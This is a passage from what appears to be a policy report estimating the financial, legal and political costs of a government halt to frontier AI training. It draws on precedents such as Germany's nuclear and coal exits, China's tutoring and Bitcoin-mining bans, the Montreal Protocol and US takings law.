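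The calculation covers every American company, including banks, supermarkets and drugmakers, though Krugman notes that AI-related companies made up almost half of the S&P 500 and had caused most of the rise in the ratio. It starts from prices before the October fall, so part of the $25 trillion had already been lost when he published it. He uses 2019 only as an example, and the answer depends heavily on the year chosen. Stock market value has averaged 88% of GDP since 1970 and reached a record 238.5% in June 2026, according to Exame's *Bolha da IA pode custar 80% do PIB dos EUA em riqueza* (2026). A fall from the record to the average would erase more than $45 trillion.

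Krugman did not say that the ratio would return to its 2019 level, or how likely that was, and he admitted to being less sure about AI than he had been about the housing bubble. His $25 trillion figure needs a probability before it can go into the formula at the start of this section. Someone who thinks such a fall has a 10% chance of happening would subtract $2.5 trillion from the cost of a halt to shareholders, and someone who thinks it has a 50% chance would subtract $12.5 trillion. Opponents of a halt cannot use the $25 trillion as its cost either, because the calculation does not estimate the effect of a halt.

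### A collapse leaves the chips usable

A collapse and a halt could reduce a data center's value by the same amount but have very different effects. After a collapse, bankrupt owners can sell their chips cheaply to anyone, as happened with fibre-optic cable after 2000, and the buyers can use them for any work. If the most valuable use is training a new frontier model, buyers will probably use the chips for that. A collapse might slow frontier AI by making investors cautious, but it would also make each training run cheaper.

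A training halt would bar chips from frontier training, and a compute shutdown would bar them from every use. So if a collapse and a halt each cut the price of the same chips by $60 million, society would lose more from the halt, because the law would prevent some of the work the chips could still do. Preventing that work is the purpose of a halt, but it means that a $1 loss in a collapse does not fully offset a $1 loss in a halt.

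Cheap reuse has limits even without a law imposing a halt. In September a developer borrowed $1.1 billion at 9.25% for a Virginia data center that CoreWeave had agreed to rent in full for 15 years. Wallstreetcn noted that if CoreWeave failed, a building designed only for AI would be hard to let to another tenant. Another AI company may take it over in a boom, as Anthropic did with a campus that Microsoft had given up, but there might be no such tenant in a collapse. The building could then stand empty for years, as it could under a halt.

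### A halt would get the blame for both

If a government imposed a halt during a collapse, most people would blame the halt for the whole loss. Suppose AI shares have already fallen by $6 trillion and would fall by another $1 trillion without a halt. The government announces a halt, and they fall by another $4 trillion instead. The halt has cost shareholders $3 trillion of the $10 trillion total. Executives who had borrowed too much would be glad to blame the halt for the rest, and nobody could prove them wrong, because nobody could observe how far shares would have fallen without it.

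Supporters of a halt could make the opposite mistake and underestimate its cost. If a government had announced a halt on the morning of November 25, when Anthropic's shares were below $74, supporters would have said that the boom was already over and that the law had cost investors almost nothing. Without a halt, the shares closed at $106.45 five days later, according to Newsit's *Wall Street* (2026).

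## What happened when governments shut down other industries?

No government has halted frontier AI, but several have shut down other legal and profitable industries. Courts, ministries and researchers have recorded the effects, which varied widely for owners. German utilities received billions of euros for closing power stations over many years, while Chinese tutoring companies lost most of their business within months and received nothing.

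### Germany's nuclear exit

Germany twice changed its rules on how long nuclear reactors could run. A 2002 law let each plant generate a fixed amount of electricity before it had to close, but set no closing dates. In December 2010 a new government raised those limits enough to keep the plants open for another 12 years on average. In March 2011 a tsunami led to meltdowns at Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant, and that summer the German parliament cancelled the extension and gave every plant a closing date. Eight reactors that were already offline never restarted, and the last plants had until the end of 2022 to close.

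The utilities sued and lost most of the case. The Federal Constitutional Court's *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (2016) explains that the law was not an expropriation, because the state had ended a use of the reactors without acquiring anything for itself or anyone else. The judges also held that parliament did not have to pay for cancelling the 12-year extension, because it had granted the extension for political reasons, not in return for anything the companies had done, and the companies had had little time to adapt to it. They allowed parliament to respond to a change in public fears, even though Fukushima had revealed no new danger.

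The court made two exceptions. The utilities had accepted the original exit in a bargain that included the 2002 electricity allotments, and Germany had to compensate the two that would still have unused allotments when their plants closed. It also owed some compensation to companies that had invested in their reactors between December 8, 2010, when parliament approved the extension, and March 16, 2011, when the environment ministry announced a moratorium.

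Germany did not settle the compensation for its nuclear phaseout until 2021. A 2018 law offered up to €1 billion, according to World Nuclear News' *Germany agrees compensation for nuclear phaseout*. The Federal Constitutional Court's *The Sixteenth Amendment of 10 July 2018 to the Atomic Energy Act* (2020) explains that the law never took effect because it depended on a binding statement from the European Commission, and the government had only an informal letter. The judges also found the law's terms unreasonable because a utility first had to try to sell its unused allotment to competitors without knowing which offers it could refuse and still be compensated.

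In March 2021 the government settled with all four utilities for €2.428 billion, Clean Energy Wire reported. Vattenfall received €1.425 billion, RWE €880 million, EnBW €80 million and E.ON €42.5 million. About €2.3 billion was for electricity that Vattenfall and RWE could not produce in their own plants, and the rest was for wasted investment. The environment ministry said the price was well below what the companies had first demanded, but Friends of the Earth Germany called it much too high.

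The settlement was worth about 0.07% of Germany's GDP that year. The owners lost more than that, because nobody compensated them for the extension, which was worth about 200 reactor-years of output across 17 reactors. But they had held the extension for only a few months, so cancelling it mostly returned them to the terms of 2002. Germany kept to the exit and closed the final three reactors in April 2023, three and a half months late because Russia had cut off gas supplies.

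The case understates the losses from an AI halt in one way, because the reactors were decades old and had already earned back most of their cost, whereas most AI chips are less than three years old. It overstates them in another, because a reactor barred from producing electricity is useless, while a chip barred from training frontier models can still run existing ones.

### Coal: paying owners and regions

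Germany negotiated its coal exit before passing it into law. In June 2018 the government appointed a commission of political, business and social groups, which in January 2019 proposed ending coal power by 2038, according to a European Commission document. Operators of plants burning lignite, a soft brown coal, would agree on closing dates with the government, while owners of hard-coal plants would bid for payments to close early.

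Germany's two main lignite companies are to receive up to €4.35 billion, with €2.6 billion for RWE and €1.75 billion for LEAG, according to Enerdata's *EU Commission approves €1.75bn German plan to close lignite-fire power plants*. LEAG's plants will close in stages between 2028 and 2038. Of its share, €1.2 billion covers costs such as restoring mined land and supporting workers, and does not depend on when the plants close. The other €550 million is conditional, European Newsroom reports.

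Germany promised the coal regions up to €40 billion by 2038 for railways, research institutes and other projects, about nine times the payments to the two companies.

Owners stood to lose much more if coal power ended sooner. *Concentration of asset owners exposed to power sector stranded assets* (von Dulong, 2023) cites an estimate that ending it in 2030 instead of 2038 could cost a single German company €4.8 billion. Yet RWE agreed in 2022 to stop by 2030, and its compensation was still €2.6 billion when the European Commission approved it the following year, according to DW's *EU approves Germany's payments for early coal exit* (2023). Rising carbon prices had probably made lignite less profitable by then. If so, part of the compensation covered losses that would have happened anyway. A government that compensated AI investors during a crash would face the same problem.

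The Netherlands was less generous. Its 2019 law bans coal power from 2030, and a Dutch court ruled in 2022 that the utilities RWE and Uniper were owed no compensation, partly because they had about ten years to adapt.

An AI company would gain less than a coal company from ten years' notice, because its current chips would be worn out or obsolete by then. The notice would mainly protect data-center buildings and power connections, and stop companies from buying chips they would not have time to use. It would also leave frontier AI running for ten more years, which would defeat the purpose of the halt.

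### China's tutoring ban

In July 2021 China banned companies that taught school subjects from making a profit, raising money on the stock market, or teaching on weekends and school holidays. The government wanted to reduce the pressure on children and the cost to parents. When the news leaked, the New York-listed shares of two of the largest companies, New Oriental and TAL, fell 54% and 71% in one day.

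Existing companies had until the end of the year to become non-profits. By October 2022 the number of tutoring centers for school subjects had fallen from 124,000 to fewer than 5,000, according to China's education ministry. The state paid the owners nothing. New Oriental's founder, Yu Minhong, said the company had dismissed 60,000 employees and lost 80% of its revenue. It had spent nearly 20 billion yuan (about $3 billion) on refunds to parents, severance pay and cancelled leases.

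The ban remained in force, but many families hired private tutors illegally, often at higher prices, and enforcement appears to have eased since. New Oriental survived by teaching subjects the ban did not cover and selling groceries on livestreams.

For shareholders, the tutoring ban is probably the closest parallel to an AI halt. Investors had valued the tutoring companies for their growth, and the law ended that growth without warning. TAL's one-day fall of 71% is close to the 69% that McCluskey's model predicts for frontier developers at the start of a two-year pause. But the ban took away most of what TAL was already selling, whereas a training halt would let developers keep selling their existing models. The tutoring companies also owned little equipment, so their collapse is almost no help in predicting what would happen to the lenders who financed data centers.

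### China's ban on cryptocurrency mining

Bitcoin miners run specialised computers that compete to record transactions, and earn new coins when they succeed. In May 2021 China's government announced a crackdown on mining, and within weeks several provinces had ordered mines to close. A national ban followed in September. The government paid no compensation in this case either.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China's share of the world's Bitcoin mining fell from 44% in May 2021 to almost nothing in July. Miners shipped their machines abroad or sold them cheaply, and the United States soon became the largest mining country. Worldwide mining fell by about half but recovered by the end of the year. China was back to about a fifth of the total by January 2022, because some miners were operating in secret.

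If a country halted frontier AI on its own, owners could move their chips abroad in the same way. Chips and servers make up most of a data center's cost, so most of its value could be flown out. The owner would lose the buildings and some months of income. This mobility makes a ban less expensive for owners but also less effective at stopping the activity. Frontier training would be harder to move than a Bitcoin mine, though. Miners need only cheap electricity and an internet connection, and can run a few machines on their own, while a frontier cluster needs a huge power supply, advanced cooling and fast links between its chips. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would also bar members from selling chips to countries outside the agreement.

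### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. But they damaged the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the late 1990s. They soon replaced that target with a complete phase-out, which rich countries had to finish by 1996 and poorer ones by 2010.

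In 1990, rich countries set up a fund that paid the extra cost of switching in poorer countries, such as new equipment for a refrigerator factory that had to change coolants. The fund has received more than $4 billion. Manufacturers in rich countries generally bore the cost themselves, but it was modest because they could sell the replacements. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, earned only about 2% of its revenue from them and announced in 1988 that it would stop making them.

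Limits on production can enrich producers, because scarcity raises the price of what they are still allowed to sell. The United States began taxing CFCs in 1990, partly to capture that profit. Owners of existing AI chips could make a similar profit if a treaty restricted the supply of new ones.

Every member of the United Nations has joined the phase-out, and it has lasted. Scientists detected illegal production of one CFC in the 2010s, mostly in eastern China, but emissions fell again after they published their findings.

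Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, cites the Montreal Protocol as a precedent for an AI treaty but warns that AI is a much bigger industry. He compares the CFC market, about $10 billion, with NVIDIA's stock market value, then $4 trillion. It is fairer to compare sales with sales. NVIDIA's data-center business now sells chips at a rate of about $430 billion a year, roughly 43 times the CFC market, or 15 times after adjusting for inflation since 1987.

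The bigger difference is that a training halt leaves no legal substitute for someone who wants a more capable model than any that exists, because the law forbids larger models. A refrigerator with a new coolant, by contrast, keeps food just as cold.

### What climate economists have learned about stranded assets

Leaving much of the world's oil, gas and coal in the ground is the shutdown closest to AI in scale, though governments have mostly only planned it. *Macroeconomic impact of stranded fossil fuel assets* (Mercure et al., 2018) estimated the cost to owners by comparing the demand investors expect with the demand that would actually appear.

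One study took expected fossil fuel demand from an International Energy Agency forecast, then modelled a world in which governments adopt policies that would probably keep warming below 2°C and low-cost producers such as Saudi Arabia keep pumping as demand falls. Prices drop, and expensive fields in Canada and the United States can no longer cover their costs. By 2035 owners lose about $12 trillion, or $4 trillion in today's value at a discount rate of 10% a year.

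A second calculation separates the effect of new policies from the effect of technology. Even without new policies, the model predicts less demand than the agency did, because solar power and electric cars are spreading. The loss is $3 trillion when measured from that lower forecast, so roughly $1 trillion of the $4 trillion comes from investors misjudging technology. A fair estimate of an AI halt requires the same subtraction, though forecasting the spread of solar panels is easier than forecasting AI revenue.

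World GDP changes by less than 1% in the model, because gains in importing regions such as China and the European Union largely offset the exporters' losses. The importers buy less foreign fuel and gain jobs from investment in low-carbon technology. A training halt would also benefit some groups, such as customers who paid less for computing power. But Mercure and colleagues did not model how losses spread between financial companies, so the small effect on GDP does not rule out a financial crisis.

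Semieniuk, Holden and colleagues (2022), in *Stranded fossil-fuel assets translate to major losses for investors in advanced economies*, asked who would bear the loss. They estimated the lost profits of 43,439 oil and gas sites at $1.4 trillion, after discounting them by 6% a year, and followed the losses through four stages:

1. At the sites themselves, 39% of the loss falls in the OECD, the group of mostly rich countries.
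2. At the headquarters of the oil and gas companies, the OECD's share is 52%.
3. Among the companies and funds that own those companies, it is 57%.
4. Among the final owners, who are governments and individuals, it is 55.5%.

The location of an oil field is a poor guide to who loses money when it closes, and the same is true of a data center. If Meta's campus in Louisiana lost its value, shareholders and bondholders anywhere in the world could lose money. Foreigners own many American shares, so they would bear some of the losses from an AI halt even though most of the equipment is in the United States.

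Some companies could also go bankrupt. The traced losses exceeded shareholders' capital at 239 companies, by a total of $129 billion. Financial companies could lose up to $681 billion if the same loss is counted at every firm it passes through, more than the $250 billion to $500 billion of bad mortgage assets on their books before the 2008 crisis. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the danger, because banks were only moderately exposed and investment funds held most of the risk.

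The lost revenue that would have paid workers and suppliers was about four times as large as the lost profits, though many of them could find other jobs or customers. Semieniuk and Holden also warn that investors who expect a government to rescue them may keep funding drilling for oil that nobody will be allowed to sell. AI companies that expected compensation for a halt would likewise have less reason to stop buying chips.

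### Could governments protect small savers?

A follow-up study, *Potential pension fund losses should not deter high-income countries* (Semieniuk, Chancel and colleagues, 2023), looked at how these losses would be shared among households. Americans would lose about $350 billion, with two-thirds falling on the richest tenth. Only 3.5% would fall on the poorer half, so the government could cover that half's losses in full for $12 billion. Doing the same in Europe would cost $9 billion. The calculation assumes that every dollar of financial assets is equally likely to be lost, whoever owns it, and it leaves out lost wages.

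The $350 billion is close to the $370 billion that owners of AI equipment might lose in the middle case for a training halt. But losses from falling share prices could be much larger. If American households lost $11 trillion, as in the milder version of McCluskey's scenario, and the losses were spread as in the fossil-fuel case, the poorer half would lose about $385 billion, more than 30 times as much as in that case. Much of this loss would be a forgone benefit rather than a direct cost, and some would reverse within a year, but neither fact would help a family that had to sell its investments when prices were lowest.

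### Lost profits or unrecovered costs?

Von Dulong instead measured the construction costs that owners have not yet recovered when their power stations close. By that measure, keeping warming below 2°C would leave owners with more than $500 billion in unrecovered costs between 2021 and 2050, mostly on coal plants. *The 2024 report of the Lancet Countdown on health and climate change* (2024) estimates that a stricter limit of 1.5°C would cause losses of $164.5 billion on existing coal plants between 2025 and 2034 alone.

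The choice of measure makes a large difference for AI too. If the H100 chip in the earlier example is switched off after three of its six years, the unrecovered cost is $20,000 and the lost income is $36,000. Opponents of a halt will prefer to count lost income, while a government working out compensation will prefer to count unrecovered cost.

Von Dulong also argues that a few large owners can organise resistance more easily than many small ones. In India a single company owns most of the power stations at risk, while American ownership is more evenly spread. Ownership of AI equipment is closer to India's, since four companies own perhaps $1 trillion of it.

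### How AI compares with the industries that governments closed

The table gives each industry's size around the time of the decision. The figures are rough and show only the order of magnitude.

| Industry | Yearly sales as a share of output | Notice | Who received money | Other uses for the assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German nuclear power | 0.3% of GDP | None to 11 years | Four utilities | Almost none |
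| German lignite power | 0.2% of GDP | Up to 18 years | Two companies, workers and coal regions | Few, apart from the sites |
| Chinese school tutoring | 0.7% of GDP | About five months | Nobody | Classrooms and staff could teach other subjects |
| Chinese Bitcoin mining | Under 0.1% of GDP | Weeks | Nobody | The same work abroad |
| CFCs | 0.06% of world output | Up to 9 years in rich countries, 23 in poorer ones | Firms in poorer countries | Many factories could switch chemicals |
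| American AI | About 1% of GDP, plus investment of 2.5% | Not decided | Not decided | Inference, after a training halt |

Relative to the economy, AI's sales are only slightly larger than those of Chinese tutoring, but its investment is much larger. None of the other industries was building new capacity at anything close to AI's rate of 2.5% of GDP a year when its government acted, so closing them eliminated few construction jobs and left few sites half-finished. Most were mature, and their owners mainly lost income from equipment they already had. An AI halt would interrupt a boom, and the sudden end of orders would add to the losses on existing equipment.

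Owners' losses seem to have depended more on how fast the shutdown was than on how large the industry was. Germany's coal companies are closing a larger industry than China's Bitcoin miners did, but they can use their plants for years and plan around the closing dates, which the tutoring companies could not do. An AI halt announced in response to an emergency would probably look more like the Chinese bans, and one that followed long treaty negotiations more like the Montreal Protocol.

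These cases are also a biased sample because they include only industries that governments closed, and governments are more likely to close an industry when doing so is cheap or its owners are weak. Germany paid small sums and China paid nothing, but this is weak evidence of what the owners of a much larger industry could demand.

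## Could a halt be designed to cost less?

A government that halted frontier AI development could compensate owners and give them time to adapt, as Germany did with its coal companies. It could also choose which chips keep running. But nearly every choice that makes a halt cheaper for the industry either makes cheating easier or shifts the cost to someone else.

### Keeping inference legal

Letting owners keep running existing models saves more than any other design choice. It preserves a little under $300 billion a year in revenue and lowers the loss on the largest buyers' equipment from about $870 billion in a compute shutdown to about $370 billion in the middle case for a training halt.

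The drawback is that the chips remain available for forbidden training. Scher and colleagues write that if governments dismantled existing chips and chip factories, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild, giving others time to intervene. With the chips still in place, it could start training quickly. Scher and colleagues accept this risk because they are optimistic about inspections backed by governments willing to enforce the rules.

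Those inspections would be intrusive, since inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips. If rivals still did not trust the results, Barnett suggests, governments could show them everything the chips are running, which might expose trade secrets and customers' data. Barnett and colleagues also list chips that can only do inference. They think these would take significant work but are closer to use than controls built into ordinary chips. However, owners would have to buy new chips.

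*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes a scenario in which member countries hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, and any of them can stop development by withholding its key. This would make cheating harder, but a lender would have to worry that a dispute over Taiwan could shut down a data center in Texas.

Better monitoring would be worth paying for in advance. If keeping inference legal saves equipment owners $500 billion, each percentage point that monitoring adds to the chance that rival governments will accept legal inference is worth $5 billion to the owners.

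### Giving notice

Advance notice of a halt lets owners earn money from their chips before it begins. On the earlier assumptions, the four largest buyers' equipment will be worth about $1.16 trillion at the end of 2026. If they then bought nothing more, ageing would reduce its value to about $990 billion after one year and $830 billion after two.

But the companies might well keep buying chips. In Zeoli's example, an H100 that cost $40,000 earned $50,300 in its first two years, so two years' notice would have been enough time to profit from a new chip. If the companies kept to their plans, the value of the equipment at risk would grow to about $1.9 trillion by the end of 2027. Many orders would also remain in force, because some buyers, including Anthropic, cannot cancel their largest contracts.

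Advance notice would also set off a rush to train the largest possible models before the deadline, because those might be the best anyone could legally sell for years. Barnett warns that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips. Research would also continue during the notice period, and by the estimates he cites, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. Training DeepSeek-V3 took three times the computation the draft treaty would allow, so even at the slowest of those rates, a year's notice would let developers match it without exceeding the limit.

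The government could avoid much of this by having the rules take effect on different dates. It could ban large training runs and let buyers cancel chip orders from the day of the announcement. Data center owners would then have a year or two to finish buildings, renegotiate leases and find inference customers before the other rules took effect. They would lose the income from a last round of training, but lenders would still have time to prepare.

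### Limiting new chips

Barnett and colleagues also describe a moratorium on making AI chips. Rival governments could check compliance fairly easily, because only dozens of factories make advanced chips, and satellite images and electricity use show whether a factory is running.

A moratorium would act like a cap on output, raising rents at existing data centers at the expense of chipmakers and their suppliers. It would probably be safer for lenders than a training halt, since data-center loans depend on rents, but much worse for Taiwan and South Korea.

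A moratorium on new chips would work better the earlier it started. In 2025, Barnett and colleagues wrote that the chips needed for dangerous AI might not exist yet, but the world's stock of AI chips tripled that year. A moratorium alone would leave developers free to train on all of them. Without replacements, most of today's chips would wear out or fail over the following decade, so a long moratorium would gradually become a compute shutdown.

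### Going slower, or stopping for a limited time

A slowdown might cost equipment owners $50 billion, about a seventh of the loss in the middle case for a training halt. If a developer would otherwise finish a new model every six months, a three-month waiting period would reduce its pace by a third. The same models would still arrive, but later. The delay may be enough if safety researchers mainly need more time, but it would achieve little if nobody finds a way to make the later models safe. A slowdown in only one country would achieve even less. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months.

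A halt with a clear end would also cost less than an open-ended one. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* notes that most proposals to limit AI plan for the restrictions to end, because they mean giving up some of AI's benefits. A known end date would help the owners of buildings and power connections, which last for decades, but not the owners of chips, which age whether or not they run. In McCluskey's model, investors' losses depend more on the rules after the pause than on its length, so a promise of light regulation afterwards could be worth more to shareholders than a shorter pause.

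But a halt with a fixed end date could end before the danger has passed. Scher and colleagues would instead end it when certain conditions are met, such as a years-long record of success in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Bondholders could not predict when that would happen.

### Buying chips

After a training halt, a government could buy the chips no longer needed for training and retire them. Suppose the equipment at risk is worth $1 trillion, chips and servers make up 61% of that, and the halt frees 30% of those. Buying them would cost about $180 billion, or 0.6% of American GDP, plus something for the buildings left empty. The remaining chips would then earn about as much as before, which would protect their owners and lenders. Fewer chips would also be available for secret training. Taxpayers would pay for this, and customers would miss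 out on cheaper AI.

An auction would help the government find out what it must pay chip owners to retire their equipment. Texas already authorises similar payments to large electricity users, including data centers, that win a competition to cut their demand in grid emergencies, according to Mondaq's *State Regulation of Data Centers*. The government should compare bids by computing power, because the cheapest chips are usually old ones that matter least for frontier training. If one owner asks $6,000 for an old chip and another asks $24,000 for a new one that is six times as powerful, the new chip costs a third less per unit of computing power.

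Ramzanali also suggests that after a market crash, governments could buy data centers from bankrupt neoclouds and financing companies at a steep discount, as long as their bidding doesn't push up the price, and run them as a public cloud for researchers. This would be harder to defend after a halt, because the government's own law would have lowered the price and the owners would call the purchase confiscation.

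Compensation therefore depends heavily on the valuation date. If a chip was worth $30,000 before anyone expected a halt and $15,000 afterwards, paying the later price makes the owner bear the whole loss. When the American government takes property, courts generally ignore price changes caused by the government's own project, which favours the earlier date. But the earlier price may be inflated by a bubble, and in November 2026 AI prices moved so fast that a week could make a large difference. Paying the unrecovered cost, which was $20,000 for the three-year-old H100 in the earlier example, avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on market prices.

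The government would also have to discourage companies from building just to collect compensation, the danger that Semieniuk and Holden saw for oil. It could pay only for chips that companies had bought before it first published its plan, and refuse to pay for lost profits. It could also pay only for chips that owners have declared to inspectors, which would help inspectors find them because anyone who hid a cluster would forfeit the payment.

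The economist Dean Baker argues against bailing out the industry in *After the AI Bubble Crashes* (2026). Matthew Scherer of the Open Markets Institute, a group critical of large technology companies, does the same in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call* (2026). Ramzanali would accept financial relief only if the public got something in return, such as shares in the companies. These writers are discussing a crash that investors brought on themselves, and their argument is weaker when a law causes the losses. It still counts against compensating shareholders for growth they had hoped for. McCluskey's figure of $20 trillion in losses is nearly three times what the federal government spends in a year, so any compensation would have to be limited to direct costs.

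### When would American law require payment?

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. Courts treat seizure and regulation very differently. *Sheetz v. County of El Dorado* (Hodges and La Fetra, 2025) quotes the Supreme Court's 2021 *Cedar Point* decision, under which the question is whether the government has taken property "for itself or someone else" or has only restricted how the owner uses it.

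The government nearly always has to pay for property it seizes, whether land or movable goods. In *Horne* (2015) the Supreme Court ruled for raisin growers whom the government had ordered to hand over part of their crop. The same rule would probably cover confiscated chips. Thomas Merrill of Columbia Law School proposes a narrower reading, under which the government owes compensation only when it uses the property as an input to a public project. That would clearly cover chips seized for a public cloud, but might not cover chips seized for destruction.

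For regulation, courts usually apply the test from *Penn Central* (1978). New York had refused to let the owners of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower on top of it. *Regulatory takings in the United States*, an encyclopedia article, lists three factors:

1. the economic impact on the owner;
2. how far the rule interferes with expectations on which the owner invested;
3. the character of the government's action.

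The terminal's owners lost, partly because they could still use it as a station. The test almost always favours the government, according to the same article.

A training halt looks much like the Grand Central case, because chip owners could keep selling inference. In the middle scenario their equipment loses 37% of its value, and the Supreme Court has upheld rules that cut the value of land by 75% or more. Owners have a better argument about their expectations, because a company could say that the government had invited it to build. Ramzanali notes that President Trump ordered federal agencies to encourage data centers with loans, grants and tax incentives. On balance, a court would probably not order the government to compensate owners.

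Inspections under a training halt might still cost the government money. The draft treaty would put inspectors in private data centers. In *Cedar Point*, the Supreme Court held that a California rule letting union organizers onto farms was a taking, which requires compensation. The court made an exception for reasonable safety inspections, but it did not consider inspections by foreign countries such as China.

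If a compute shutdown leaves the chips with their owners, it is harder to predict whether the government would have to compensate them. In 1942 the government closed the country's gold mines to free up miners and machinery for the war, and in *Central Eureka Mining* (1958) the Supreme Court refused compensation because the government had never taken possession. When the government took over coal mines in 1943 to prevent a strike, the Court ordered it to compensate an owner. In *Lucas* (1992) the Court held that the government must normally pay when a rule wipes out the whole value of land, but added that owners of movable property should know new rules might make it worthless. The *Lucas* rule is a poor fit for both AI chips, which would lose nearly all their value but are movable, and data-center buildings, which count as land but would keep some value. A neocloud with no other business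 would have the strongest claim under the *Penn Central* test.

The law thus gives governments an incentive to leave the chips with their owners, switched off, when confiscation would be more secure.

Whether the government would owe compensation for models is a separate question, because they are not physical property. Marien (2025) analyses the law that required TikTok's Chinese parent company to sell the app or face a ban. He concludes that the government owes no compensation for banning foreign web services, but concedes that the Supreme Court has given little guidance on intangible assets or national security. AI developers will certainly try to claim compensation. According to Lawfare, xAI has already argued that a Californian law requiring it to publish information about its training data was an uncompensated taking.

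Congress could always pay more than the Constitution requires.

### Claims under investment treaties

Many governments have signed treaties that let foreign investors take the government to international arbitration for expropriation or unfair treatment. The Swedish utility Vattenfall used one to claim about €4.7 billion from Germany over its nuclear exit, and dropped the case as part of the 2021 settlement.

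Arbitrators often accept safety rules. In 2005 a tribunal rejected a claim by Methanex, a Canadian company that made an ingredient of a petrol additive banned in California. It reasoned that a rule that serves a public purpose and treats all companies alike is not an expropriation, unless the government had specifically promised the investor not to make such a rule. A training halt would probably pass this test, but confiscation without payment would not. A halt could still be expensive for governments that made such promises to attract data centers.

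The United States has no such treaty with Japan, Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates, so investors like SoftBank could not bring a claim directly. They might bring one through a subsidiary in a country that does have a treaty, such as Singapore. Governments that host American-owned data centers could face more claims than the US government would. Members of a halt agreement could prevent many of these claims by amending their investment treaties, though that would remove a protection some investors had relied on.

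### Lending, spending and help for workers

After a halt, the Federal Reserve could lend to banks and, in an emergency, to other financial firms. This would keep sound lenders from having to sell good loans at panic prices, but it could not restore the value of bad ones. Emergency lending would therefore help more after a training halt, when most data centers would still earn rent, than after a compute shutdown.

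The Federal Reserve could also cut interest rates, as it did by 4.75 percentage points in 2001. Krugman warns that a collapse in AI investment could leave the economy in a liquidity trap, in which interest rates are near zero and cannot fall much further, or that inflation could force the Federal Reserve to raise rates, according to EconoTimes' *Krugman Outlines AI, Inflation and Debt Risks to U.S. Economy* (2026). Since inflation is already high, a rise in rates is the more immediate danger.

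That makes the response more dependent on government spending. Krugman, in *After the Bubble Bursts*, expects the response to an AI bust to be too weak to prevent a painful recession. In November he forecast that the White House and Congress would not agree on any fiscal response to a bust within two years. IBTimes UK reports that Furman was less sure, because President Trump had acted aggressively during the pandemic and might want to sign stimulus cheques. Bernstein noted that the budget deficit already exceeds 6% of GDP.

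Krugman's reason is convincing for a bust, especially now that the Democrats have won Congress. It applies less well to a halt that Congress enacts, because the two sides would already have agreed on something difficult and could include economic support in the same bill. If a president alone ordered an emergency shutdown, the support would need a separate agreement, and Krugman's forecast would apply in full.

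Help for workers would be the cheapest part. During the pandemic Congress added $600 a week, and later $300, to unemployment benefits and extended them to gig workers. The programme cost $120 billion a month at its peak, according to Ramzanali, who thinks it worked well and barely discouraged people from looking for jobs. For the 600,000 to 900,000 people who might lose their jobs in a training halt, an extra $600 a week for six months would cost $9 billion to $14 billion, far less than buying chips. States would need to modernise their computer systems first, since outdated ones delayed payments during the pandemic.

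Ramzanali also proposes a digital version of the Works Progress Administration, the agency that employed millions of Americans during the Great Depression. It would match unemployed software developers and designers with public agencies that need them. A halt would itself create some suitable jobs for inspectors who understand AI chips. Electricians in a town like Pecos would need different work, such as jobs on the power grid.

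### Two packages

The table compares a carefully designed training halt with a sudden compute shutdown. In the training halt, large runs stop at once, companies buy no more chips, and the other rules take effect a year later.

| | Training halt with notice and legal inference | Sudden compute shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the four largest buyers' equipment | About $315 billion | About $870 billion |
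| Lenders' losses on $1.4 trillion of debt | Less than $220 billion to $420 billion | Up to $1.2 trillion |
| AI revenue lost | None at first | Just under $300 billion a year |
| Fall in American demand or output | About 1% of GDP, partly spread over the notice period | At least 1.6% of GDP, before the wealth effect |
| Compensation required by the US Constitution | Probably little or none | Uncertain if owners keep the chips; nearly certain if the government seizes them |
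| What inspectors must verify | That running chips do no forbidden training | That the chips have no power |

The $315 billion estimate comes from applying the middle-case loss of 37% to equipment that has aged for a year. Advance notice would mainly help lenders, builders and tenants. It would not reduce the fall in share prices, which would come on the day of the announcement.

The shutdown's advantage is that inspectors can verify it easily. A cheating country would not necessarily take longer to resume training, because an owner can switch the chips back on. Only dismantling the chips would add years to the time needed to resume.

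A government might have to use both packages in turn. Barnett and colleagues describe a "last-minute wake-up", in which leaders act only after AI has caused serious harm, first with emergency measures and then with lasting controls on computing power. If the emergency shutdown lasted three months and inference then resumed under inspection, the industry would lose about $75 billion in sales on top of the cost of the training halt. During those months, lenders would not know whether the chips would ever run again, so some might refuse to renew loans that a neocloud could otherwise have repaid.

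## Do the costs make a ban politically impossible?

Even if a halt were well worth its cost, it might never become law, because the people who would pay for it are easier to organise than the people it would protect. The economist Mancur Olson made the general argument in the 1960s. Suppose a halt would cost one company $10 billion and be worth $100 to each of 340 million Americans, or $34 billion in all. The company would gladly spend $1 billion to prevent the halt, but few people would give up an afternoon to defend $100, especially if they can hope that others will do the work.

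Timing makes the imbalance worse. Owners, lenders and builders would start losing money within days or months, and could say how much. The benefit is a lower chance of disaster, and if the halt worked, nobody would see the disaster it prevented. A senator who voted for it could not name anyone it had saved when opponents pointed to abandoned building sites.

### The appeal to growth and pensions

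The Trump administration has made the economic argument openly. In November 2025 David Sacks, then the president's adviser on AI, wrote on X that AI-related investment accounted for half of GDP growth and that a reversal would risk a recession. He took the figure from The Wall Street Journal. It matches the broadest estimate discussed earlier, but most estimates that subtract imports are around a third or lower. His warning is more plausible than his figure, because losing both the investment and the stock market gains could bring the economy close to a recession.

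Trump has relied at least as much on rivalry with China. He opposes slowing AI development because he fears China would gain an advantage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). In August 2026 he posted that towns should refuse data centers only if they want to end up "backwards and poor", as Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reported. A treaty that also bound China would address his fear of losing an advantage, provided inspections worked, but not his warning that towns without data centers will end up poor.

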